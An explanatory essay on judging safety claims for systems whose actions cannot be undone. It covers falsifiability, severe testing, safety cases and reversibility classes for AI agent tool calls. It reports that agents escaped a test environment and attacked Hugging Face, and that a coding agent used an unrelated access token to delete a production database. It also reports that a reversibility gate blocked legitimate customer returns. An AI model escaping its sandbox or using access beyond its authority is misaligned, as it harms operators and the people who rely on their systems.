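# Assessing the strength of safety claims for systems that take irreversible actions

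## What does it mean to claim that a system is safe?

A safety claim is a statement that a named system, used in stated conditions, will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Manufacturers make such claims for valves, infusion pumps, aircraft and software agents, and regulators rely on them when they license equipment for use. A false claim usually comes to light through a tolerable failure, which the supplier then repairs. But some systems release a chemical, cut tissue, give a dose or delete the only copy of a record, after which restoring the earlier state is impossible or prohibitively expensive. When actions are irreversible in this way, people have to judge the safety claim before the event that would prove it false.

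Suppliers call their products safe on very different grounds. One can list the assumptions behind the claim, show how safety follows from them, and name in advance the observations that would oblige it to withdraw the claim. Another can say only that its machine has not hurt anyone yet. Distinguishing these cases takes a few ideas from the philosophy of science, computer science and statistics.

### The parts of a safety claim

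A shutdown valve on a pipe, such as one in a gas plant, closes when a sensor detects danger. Nobody could disprove the claim "The shutdown valve is safe", because it doesn't specify which valve is meant, what pipe it is on, or what dangers it is safe against. A full claim has six parts.

| Part | Entry for the valve |
|---|---|
| System and version | Valve V with actuator A and control software 2.3 |
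| Operating conditions | Dry gas at up to 80 bar, −20 to 60 °C, a closure test by trained staff every six months |
| Harm | Gas still flows past the valve five seconds after a shutdown signal |
| Bound | On no more than 1 in 1,000 signals |
| Duration | For ten years from installation |
| Confidence | 95% |

The full claim is that valve V, with actuator A and software 2.3, will fail to stop the gas within five seconds of a shutdown signal on no more than 1 in 1,000 signals over ten years. This assumes that the valve carries dry gas within the stated limits of pressure and temperature and undergoes a closure test every six months. The evidence justifies 95% confidence that the valve will meet this limit under these conditions. The claim is now specific enough to be proved wrong. It does not cover the valve after a software update or when carrying wet gas. A valve that slams shut when it should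 stay open may also hurt someone, and that needs a separate claim.

The bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to the valve's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective system fails to act when it is needed. The 95% describes how strongly the evidence supports that bound. People easily confuse the two, but they are separate, so an assessor can be very sure that a valve is mediocre or barely sure that it is excellent.

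Official definitions already tie safety to a particular use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes a system as safe "for a given application in a given environment". Official definitions are often vaguer about the bound. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, objects that in practice this means "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compares this to calling food "non-toxic", which is a lower standard than "edible". Reasonable people will differ on where to set the bound because it is a value judgement. Whether the valve meets the bound becomes a question of fact only once somebody has written down a number.

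### The logic of "never"

The strictest bound is zero, which means that the valve will never let gas past after the deadline. This claim covers every signal, including those nobody has sent yet, so no number of successes can establish it, though a single failure would refute it.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, based an account of knowledge on this asymmetry. He argued that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better. Einstein's theory of gravitation ruled out starlight passing the sun undeflected, so the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to Adler, who at once explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Asked how he could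 be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". But he could have read any case as a confirmation, so a thousand confirmations were worth little. Similarly, if nobody has settled what a failure would look like in a system's operating log, another quiet month adds very little evidence that the system is safe.

Computer scientists have made the idea of a prohibition exact. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P contains a step i after which no continuation β can put matters right:

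σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ⊭ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of the run, and ⊭ means "does not satisfy". A violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and is irremediable, meaning that nothing later in the run can remove it from the history. This is different from physical irreversibility. If the valve once takes six seconds to close, no later good behaviour can make it true that it always took five, even if a technician frees it within a minute and nobody is harmed. When the action is also physically irreversible, the released gas stays in the air as well.

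Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, the requirement that some good thing eventually happens. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. This distinction is useful for drafting safety claims. "The valve will close after a signal" is a liveness property, so even if gas has flowed for an hour since the signal, the claim has not been refuted. Adding "within five seconds" makes it a safety property, which an observer can refute by finding the valve still open five seconds after the signal.

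Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use tests to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform. Dijkstra concluded that an engineer who wants to demonstrate correctness has to look inside the mechanism and reason about its structure.

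His remark is slightly overstated. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a program that passes a test on every input in a finite set has been proved correct for that set. This works for a selector switch with eight positions but doesn't help much for most computers. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, which is a finite number but, for billions of bits, far too many to check.

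Kang and Kim define a program as safe only if it is safe for every input and every number of steps, so an attacker needs just one input that works. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

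### Claims about a rate

Engineers usually claim that a system fails at some low rate, such as one in a thousand or one in a million uses, and seldom that it never fails. A single failure does not contradict such a claim, but it is stronger evidence against the claim when the system has been used fewer times. If a device fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of any failure in the first thousand uses is about 0.1%, so a failure that early strongly suggests that the true rate is higher. Over the first million uses the chance is about 63%, and one failure is about what we should expect if the claim is true.

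Somebody therefore has to decide how many failures, in how many uses, will count as refuting the claim. Suppose the gas plant will withdraw its claim of 1 in 1,000 after four or more failures in the first 1,000 signals. A valve that fails at exactly the claimed rate would still have about a 2% chance of reaching that threshold. A valve with ten times the claimed failure rate would reach it about 99% of the time, but one with three times the rate would reach it only about 35% of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad valves but also reject more good ones. If each failure is an irreversible release, four is too many to wait for, so an operator also needs warning signs that come before the harm.

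Safety engineering and science treat single events differently. Popper (1959), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that single occurrences nobody can reproduce have no significance for science, and that refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect rather than a few stray observations. An accident investigator often has only one event and does not want to repeat it, but can sometimes reproduce the mechanism. For example, a laboratory can test the hypothesis that a type of valve sticks when ice forms on its stem, using a rig with water in the pipe instead of gas.

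Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", with agreement on which observable situations would mean that a theory is false. For a safety claim, such an observation is called a falsification condition. The claimant names it before the evidence comes in and must withdraw or weaken the claim if it occurs.

### Rescuing a claim after a failure

Without that agreement, a supplier can defend its claim against almost any test result. Popper listed four ways to save a theory from an unwelcome result, and all four work for claims about a plant. Suppose a valve that was predicted to close in five seconds took nine. The supplier can add an assumption, saying that there was grit in the pipe and the claim only ever covered clean gas. It can redefine "closed" to mean nine-tenths closed. It can cast doubt on the observer, in this case the flow sensor, or on the analyst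 who derived the prediction from the design.

Any of these replies might be true, since sensors do fail and grit does jam valves. Mayo (2018) discusses the underlying problem, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with many auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction proves only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Mayo's remedy is to test the possible causes separately. An engineer can send the sensor for calibration and feed grit into an identical valve.

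Popper's rule was that an added hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more than it did before. "Some unusual condition must have applied" fails this rule because a supplier could offer it after every accident. The hypothesis "this valve sticks when particles larger than half a millimetre reach the seat" is acceptable, since it predicts a failure on the test rig when an engineer adds such particles and rules out a failure when the engineer filters them out. If the plant then fits a strainer, it has a new system and a new claim. Popper would have both examined afresh instead of simply carrying over the old record of success.

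The entry *Karl Popper* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that scientists may reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction if no better rival exists. A physicist in that position has to work with the old theory. This justification is weaker for a plant manager, who can usually leave the plant switched off if there is no credible claim that it is safe.

### Severe tests

A claim may have survived because it is true or because nobody tried very hard to refute it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement with the claim and had little or no chance of finding flaws.

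Her medical example is a model that researchers at Duke University built to predict which chemotherapy would work on a given tumour. More than 100 patients signed up for trials of it between 2007 and 2010. Developers should test a model like this on samples they held back while building it. A student on the project objected that the team had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. The developers' check would therefore have come out well whether or not the model worked. When researchers at another cancer centre applied the same methods but kept the samples for building and testing separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

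*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two requirements for a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. The probability in the second requirement can be calculated. Suppose an engineer sends the valve 300 shutdown signals in independent trials under realistic conditions, and it closes in time on every one. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of at least one failure in 300 trials would be 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

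| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials would have revealed a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

The same perfect record is thus a severe test of the claim "fails less than 1% of the time" but a weak test of the claim "fails less than 0.1% of the time". A valve that fails once in a thousand signals, the limit of the claim in the first table, would pass all 300 trials about three times out of four. The figures also depend on the trials resembling real use. If the engineer ran all 300 with clean gas, they could not have revealed a valve that jams on grit.

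Selective reporting weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the supplier runs twenty batches of 300 trials, then reports only a batch without failures. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of the twenty has none is about 63%. The procedure therefore had about a 37% chance of showing that the valve can fail, rather than the apparent 95%, and a reader could not tell this from the reported batch.

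Mayo explicitly defines severity as a measure of how well somebody has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. This puts her in open dispute with many Bayesian statisticians, who start from a prior degree of belief and update it as data arrive. She criticizes van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend Bayes factors, which are ratios that compare how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. She objects that such a ratio stays the same however the experimenter decided when to stop or which hypothesis to try, and that it can favor a hypothesis over a weak rival when nobody has tested it against a serious one. The 300 clean trials illustrate the second objection. They are about 3.6 million times more probable if the valve fails 0.1% of the time than if it fails 5% of the time, but only about 3 times more probable than if it fails 0.5% of the time.

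Bayesians can fairly answer some of this. An analyst who sees all twenty batches will count their failures, and one who spreads belief over every possible rate will not overlook 0.5%. An operator deciding whether to act also wants to know how likely the claim is to be true, which severity alone does not establish. But in safety work the party that chooses and reports the tests very often wants the claim to pass, so it seems better for readers of those reports to ask first how capable the tests were of finding a flaw.

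### From unrefuted hypothesis to guarantee

Safety claims range from unrefuted hypotheses to guarantees, and most real claims fall somewhere in between. An unrefuted hypothesis is supported only by the fact that no contrary case has turned up so far. A guarantee follows from a listed set of assumptions and comes with conditions that would show it to be false.

Even a mathematical proof of safety depends on assumptions. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, typically by showing that every step of the program preserves some property. But Kang and Kim list four conditions that such a proof depends on and cannot itself establish: the software that checked the proof must accept only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the formal definition of "safe" must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. For the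 valve, a proof that the control software always sends the closing command within a second is worth having, but it rests on the assumption that the wire to the actuator is intact, which somebody has to test.

An unrefuted hypothesis can be well supported. "No failure so far" might describe three uneventful weeks, or ten years in which several hostile teams tried every way they could think of to make the system fail. Kang and Kim would give this difference little weight, because they define assurance as having a proof, which one either has or lacks. They call a system with only a clean test record "a lucky guesser at best". This is correct for universal statements but too blunt for most engineering, where the claim concerns a rate in stated conditions and tests can make some failure rates very hard to believe. Their own four conditions also suggest that test evidence matters, since engineers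 can only check by observation whether a model matches a deployed machine.

A safety claim comes closer to a guarantee when the claimant writes down its assumptions, tests each one in ways that could show it to be false, and commits in advance to which observations would refute the claim.

### The safety case and the people around it

In many industries, the document that gathers all this is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A safety case has three layers. The top layer is the claim, such as the long sentence about the valve. The middle layer is the argument, which breaks the claim into smaller ones: the sensor detects the danger, the signal arrives, the actuator has enough force, and the seat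 does not leak. The bottom layer is the evidence for each smaller claim, such as test records, calculations, a proof about the software, or maintenance logs. The method is spreading to AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems of varying capability and autonomy that covers the whole system around the model.

A system's developer normally writes its safety case. The developer knows the design best and has the most to gain from a favourable conclusion.

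The operator has to keep the system within its operating conditions, since the claim doesn't hold outside them. For a valve, this means doing the six-monthly tests. With autonomous systems, there may be nobody to do this job. Koopman asks who, or what, handles a departure from the specified environment when there is no driver to notice it.

An independent assessor looks for ways the argument could be wrong. The crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shows why this is necessary. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that contractors had produced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5 and that it amounted to a large quantity of paper. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not raised concern, even though the aircraft had pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of its fuselage.

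The regulator decides whether the case is good enough to permit use, and in doing so decides how large a bound the people exposed to the harm should have to accept. This is a value judgement that the developer should not make alone.

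## When is an action irreversible, and why does that call for stronger evidence?

Some actions, such as burning a painting, are plainly irreversible. Most are harder to classify, because whether people can undo them depends on what they saved beforehand, who has permission to make the repair, and how soon anyone notices. A deleted file may be easy to recover the next morning but impossible to recover three months later, once the last backup has expired.

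The claim that an action can be undone is itself a safety claim. To make it testable, someone has to specify the recovery procedure, the state it will restore, the conditions it needs and the time it may take. An engineer can then make the mistake deliberately on a copy of the system and try to recover from it. People seldom ask for this, and once a supplier mentions an undo button, they tend to let the system act on weaker evidence. A false claim of reversibility can therefore let an irreversible action through with almost no scrutiny.

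### Restoring and compensating

AI agents have made the question more pressing because they use software tools to edit files, change databases and send messages, often with nobody checking each step. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

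Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the others. An audit log may contain every deleted customer record, but an agent without permission to write to the customer table cannot use it to restore them. A company that publishes someone's medical history by mistake can restore the previous web page exactly, but the people who read the medical history will still know what it said.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples below come from their tests on Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database.

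| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Listing the changes queued for the next saved version in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can write back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Saving a new version in Git (a "commit") | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Creating a table in a database | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
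| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Clearing Git's queue of changes | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Running an arbitrary write command on a database | Never act autonomously |

A class applies to a call that works as intended, so it doesn't cover tool malfunctions. It also doesn't measure severity. A bank may reverse a mistaken payment for a small fee, but the customer's rent payment may already have bounced. Calls the classifier doesn't recognise go into R4 by default.

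R1 means restoring the earlier state, whereas R2 means compensating with a different state that somebody accepts as good enough. For example, if an agent creates an SQLite table that numbers its rows automatically and then removes it, an empty internal table stays behind, and hardly anyone will mind. Cancelling a flight for a fee is also compensation, but the traveller may well mind the fee. Somebody has to decide how much lasting change is acceptable, and the company is badly placed to decide that for people outside it who bear the harm.

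Recovery is also possible only for a limited time. *Backups*, a help page from the hosting company Railway, lists retention periods of 6 days for daily backups, 27 days for weekly ones and 89 days for monthly ones. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for 90 days, every backup from before the mistake has expired, even though the error could have been reversed in the first week.

### Testing whether undo works

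Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 tools R0 (changes nothing) and 115 R4 (irreversible), so by their labels, 57% of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible. They produced these draft labels with AI assistance.

Tool suppliers can already attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive" to their tools. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two. The translated hints differed from the assigned class for 118 tools, giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. An agent relying on the hints alone could have used 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires. Some of the disagreement comes from the translation itself, since no combination of hints translates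 into class R2.

A human review produced more disagreement. Sufi rated 148 tools out of a sample of 150 and matched the registry on only 75. In 67 of the 73 mismatches, Sufi thought the action was harder to undo. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, and Sufi agreed with that label for one of them. The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors, an AI system proposed most of the ratings, and no second person rated the tools. The match rate of 51% therefore doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. But the mismatches ran strongly in one direction, and many depended on who might have seen a change or who would have to carry out the recovery, which are easy to overlook when labeling an action as one that can be undone.

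Waghmare and Sufi's experiments on actual undo procedures are better evidence, though the cases are few and hand-picked. Git's documentation gives a command, the soft reset, for undoing a commit. It worked on ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a pending merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset restored the files, the queue of staged changes and the branch but lost the markers recording that a merge was under way. This happened in both test cases. The claim "a commit can be undone" was therefore false without the condition "if no merge is pending". Discovering this did no harm because the experiments used test files.

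They also found that an undo can restore the original text and still destroy later work. Suppose an agent edits a document, a colleague then edits a different paragraph, and someone restores the copy saved before the agent's edit. The original text returns byte for byte, but the colleague's work is lost. This happened in all four variants they tried. A procedure that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's paragraph. If both edits touched the same line, it left the decision to a person. An engineer who tests recovery only by comparing the result with the starting state would have approved the destructive procedure.

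Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and where the user was typing. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a richer editor was lost in all three.

The classes seem useful for deciding when to ask a human. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs against several approval rules. One rule treats any outgoing action as R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. It would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for a rule that asks before every write. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have raised the number of requests by only nine, from 1,895 to 1,904. However, it catches the 11 extra attacks only because it counts a web request as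 a possible leak, and a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

### Looser and stricter definitions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It calls an action reversible if a second action can return the world to how it was before the first. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which is unfortunate because programmers use the word for any action that has the same effect done twice as done once, such as deleting a file. It takes the idea of compensation from 1980s database research, where a "saga" is a long transaction split into steps, each paired with another step that makes up for it.

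This definition leaves out who can perform the inverse and who observed the action, and both affect how sending an email is classified. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter classification seems right for a safety claim, since the recipient may act on the first email before the correction arrives.

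The looser definition suits Zhai and colleagues' study of how an agent should adapt when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their rule is to return to the point just before the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new instructions. In simulated tasks, this produced results about as good as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5) and discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4. They also point out that if the agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, no plan can fully satisfy them. This follows directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable model wouldn't help, whereas better tools or taking the irreversible step later would. Because the experimenters assigned the classes to simulated tools, the results don't show whether real undo commands work.

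*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. Before the agent acts, a program searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensating step scores less according to its loss, and a step that consumes something permanently or has effects outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

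Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis because the program never runs it. A score of 0.99 is the author's rating of the entry, not the rate at which recovery succeeds. On simulated customer-service tasks, the method improved results in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. They also tried a version with so few usable entries that it blocked nearly every change to an airline booking. That version raised the task score about as much as the full version did (0.087 against 0.080), so the benefit may have come from refusing to act rather than from judging reversibility well.

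### The PocketOS deletion

In a case from April 2026, a company relied on a recovery claim that nobody had tested in the relevant conditions. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had told Railway's customers that they had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Further down, the article explained that the code delayed a deletion only if the request specified a delay and included certain details, such as the user's identity. The code carried out all other deletions immediately.

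On 13 April a customer ran into the exception. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) described using Railway's API, the interface that other programs use to send commands, to delete the wrong storage volume, which held a production database. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway staff had now publicly confirmed a clear counterexample to "you can undo a deletion", but the company did not change the API.

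Eleven days later an AI agent sent the same command. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The whole thing took nine seconds. How often agents exceed their authority in this way has to be measured, but this mistake became a disaster only because two recovery claims also failed.

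The 48-hour window did not apply. PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so one command deleted both, and the newest copy that Crane could still reach was three months old. Railway's help page did include the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in a list of caveats. A backup can protect well against a bad software update but not against a mistake that also deletes the backup.

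Crane wrote that for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether it could recover any of the data. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data from backups within 30 minutes after its chief executive made contact with Crane. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in addition to the backups that customers can see.

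The deletion was reversible in the sense that someone with the authority and means could restore the data. PocketOS could not restore anything without help, though Crane told Leib afterwards, "I thought we were protected." Outsiders had also already acted on the changed state, since the rental companies had to serve their Saturday customers without records. The deletion was therefore never R1, and R3 fits it best.

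Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data also does not establish that Railway can recover deleted data in general. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had erased a database's contents without deleting the volume and asked for the same recovery. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard was meant for deletions of the volume itself.

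Railway has since closed the gap. Deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, as Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This is an improvement, but the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour wait starting then would end on Sunday, so the new safety claim holds only if somebody notices the deletion over the weekend.

A company can test its own recovery claim with little effort. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a backup that nobody has ever restored as "unverified" and sets out a drill. The company restores the backup into a scratch database, compares the number of rows in each table with the live system, looks at some recent entries, and records how long the restoration took and how old the copy was. It can then put bounds on recovery time and the loss of recent data, instead of claiming only that it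 has backups. The drill can also settle whether restoring an old backup removes the newer ones, as this guide states, or leaves them on the previous volume, as Railway's *Backups* page states.

### Why irreversible harm needs stronger evidence

Engineers usually improve machines by trial and error, and after enough minor mistakes they also know roughly how often the machine fails. When a mistake is irreversible, the first evidence may be the harm itself. Drilling crews, surgeons and anyone who gives a patient a drug all take steps like this, so they need evidence from another source before they act.

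Waiting for that evidence can be valuable even to people who don't mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why, using the choice of whether to develop wild land. An owner who waits can still build next year if the land proves to have little value in its natural state, but an owner who builds now cannot go back if it proves to have a lot. Arrow and Fisher showed that comparing the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out this difference, and so favours building too often. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists now call the value of keeping the choice open an option value. It exists only if the owner will learn something in the meantime that could change the decision.

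A small example shows how much difference this makes. An action is worth 10 and carries a 0.5% chance of a hidden hazard that will cause harm. A test costs 1 and catches 90% of hazards, in which case the operator cancels the action and forgoes the 10. The test never raises a false alarm. If the harm costs 1,000, the expected values are:

Act at once: 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 5

Test first: 10 × (1 − 0.0045) − 1 − 0.0005 × 1,000 ≈ 8.5

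The 0.0045 is the chance that the test finds a hazard, and the 0.0005 is the chance that there is a hazard and the test misses it. If the operator could undo the harm for 20, acting at once would be the better choice by the same calculation.

| | Harm costs 1,000 | Harm can be undone for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Test first | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Testing pays if the chance of a hazard is above | about 1 in 900 | 1 in 9 |

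The last row comes from setting the two expected values equal. An operator who can undo the harm may reasonably skip the test on fairly weak evidence, as long as it shows that the chance of a hazard is below 1 in 9. An operator who can't undo the harm needs evidence that the chance is below about 1 in 900, a limit a hundred times stricter, even though the action, hazard and test are the same in both columns.

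The test also has to catch enough hazards. If it caught only 20% of them, testing first would be worth slightly less than 5 in the irreversible case, and the operator might as well skip it. A weak test before an irreversible action takes time and money, and can leave people feeling safer than they are. False alarms matter less in this example. The original test would still be worth running even if it wrongly stopped almost a third of safe actions.

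### The precautionary principle and the cost of waiting

These calculations need a probability for the hazard, and often nobody can defend one. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation. Under its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, from a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For an irreversible action, this means the operator has to produce evidence that the action is safe, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

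The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a gas plant spends another year testing a better shutdown valve, it runs with the worse one in the meantime, and a release during that period is as permanent as any other. In the example above, testing first is better than acting at once by about 3.5, so if the delay caused an expected harm of 4, the operator should act at once.

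Kang and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when they applied their reversibility gate to simulated retail tasks. The score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are usually entitled to request. The researchers had no record of which blocked actions would have done harm, so they offer the blocking of legitimate requests only as a plausible explanation for the drop. Still, a rule that blocks every action that cannot be undone will also block a lot of legitimate work.

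Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that bans any action with a conceivable irreversible harm. It is much weaker against the demand for stronger evidence, provided the assessor applies that demand to waiting as well as to acting. Operators often have a third choice: they can make the action easier to undo by taking a copy, adding a delay or starting with a small part. In the worked example, a backup that reduced the harm from 1,000 to 20 would be worthwhile if making it added no more than about 1.4 on the same scale, and the operator could then skip the test, assuming the backup works. If restoring it would fail more than about 22% of the time, the operator should still run the test.

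## How much does a record without failures prove?

In the last example, an operator facing an irreversible harm needed evidence that the chance of a hazard was below about 1 in 900. Suppliers often respond with a record showing that the system has run for some number of hours, or handled some number of demands, without a failure. A few assumptions are enough to calculate how much evidence such a record provides. It is usually less than people expect, and less still when the assumptions don't hold.

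### The rule of three

As in the valve's 300 trials, suppose a system fails on each demand with the same probability p, and the outcome of one demand has no effect on the next. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and an assessor can rule out every p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest p left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of 300 patients has a certain side effect, it may still affect up to 1 patient in 100.

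| Demands without a failure | Exact 95% limit on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes about 4.6/n. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more demands without a failure, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

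The operator who needs a limit of 1 in 900 has to show about 2,700 uses without a failure. The claimed limit of 1 in 1,000 for the shutdown valve requires 3,000 successful closures. A single valve tested every six months provides only 20 tests in ten years, and 20 successes only rule out failure rates above 14%. A company with 150 identical valves could pool 3,000 tests in that time, if all the valves work in the same conditions.

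Like Mayo's severity, the 95% describes the test, not the chance that a valve which passed is good. Suppose 99 of every 100 valves from a factory fail slightly more than once in 1,000 signals, and the other one never fails. All the good valves and about 5% of the bad ones will get through 3,000 signals without a failure, so roughly five in six of the valves that pass are bad. To say how likely a claim is to be true, an assessor also needs to know something about the system before the test starts.

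### The table in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic and software-based safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The level depends on the probability of failure on demand for a function that acts only when needed, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that works continuously. Annex D of part 7 (IEC, 2000) lists how much failure-free experience existing software needs for each level.

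| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands needed for 95% / 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours needed for 95% / 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million / 460 million |
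| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

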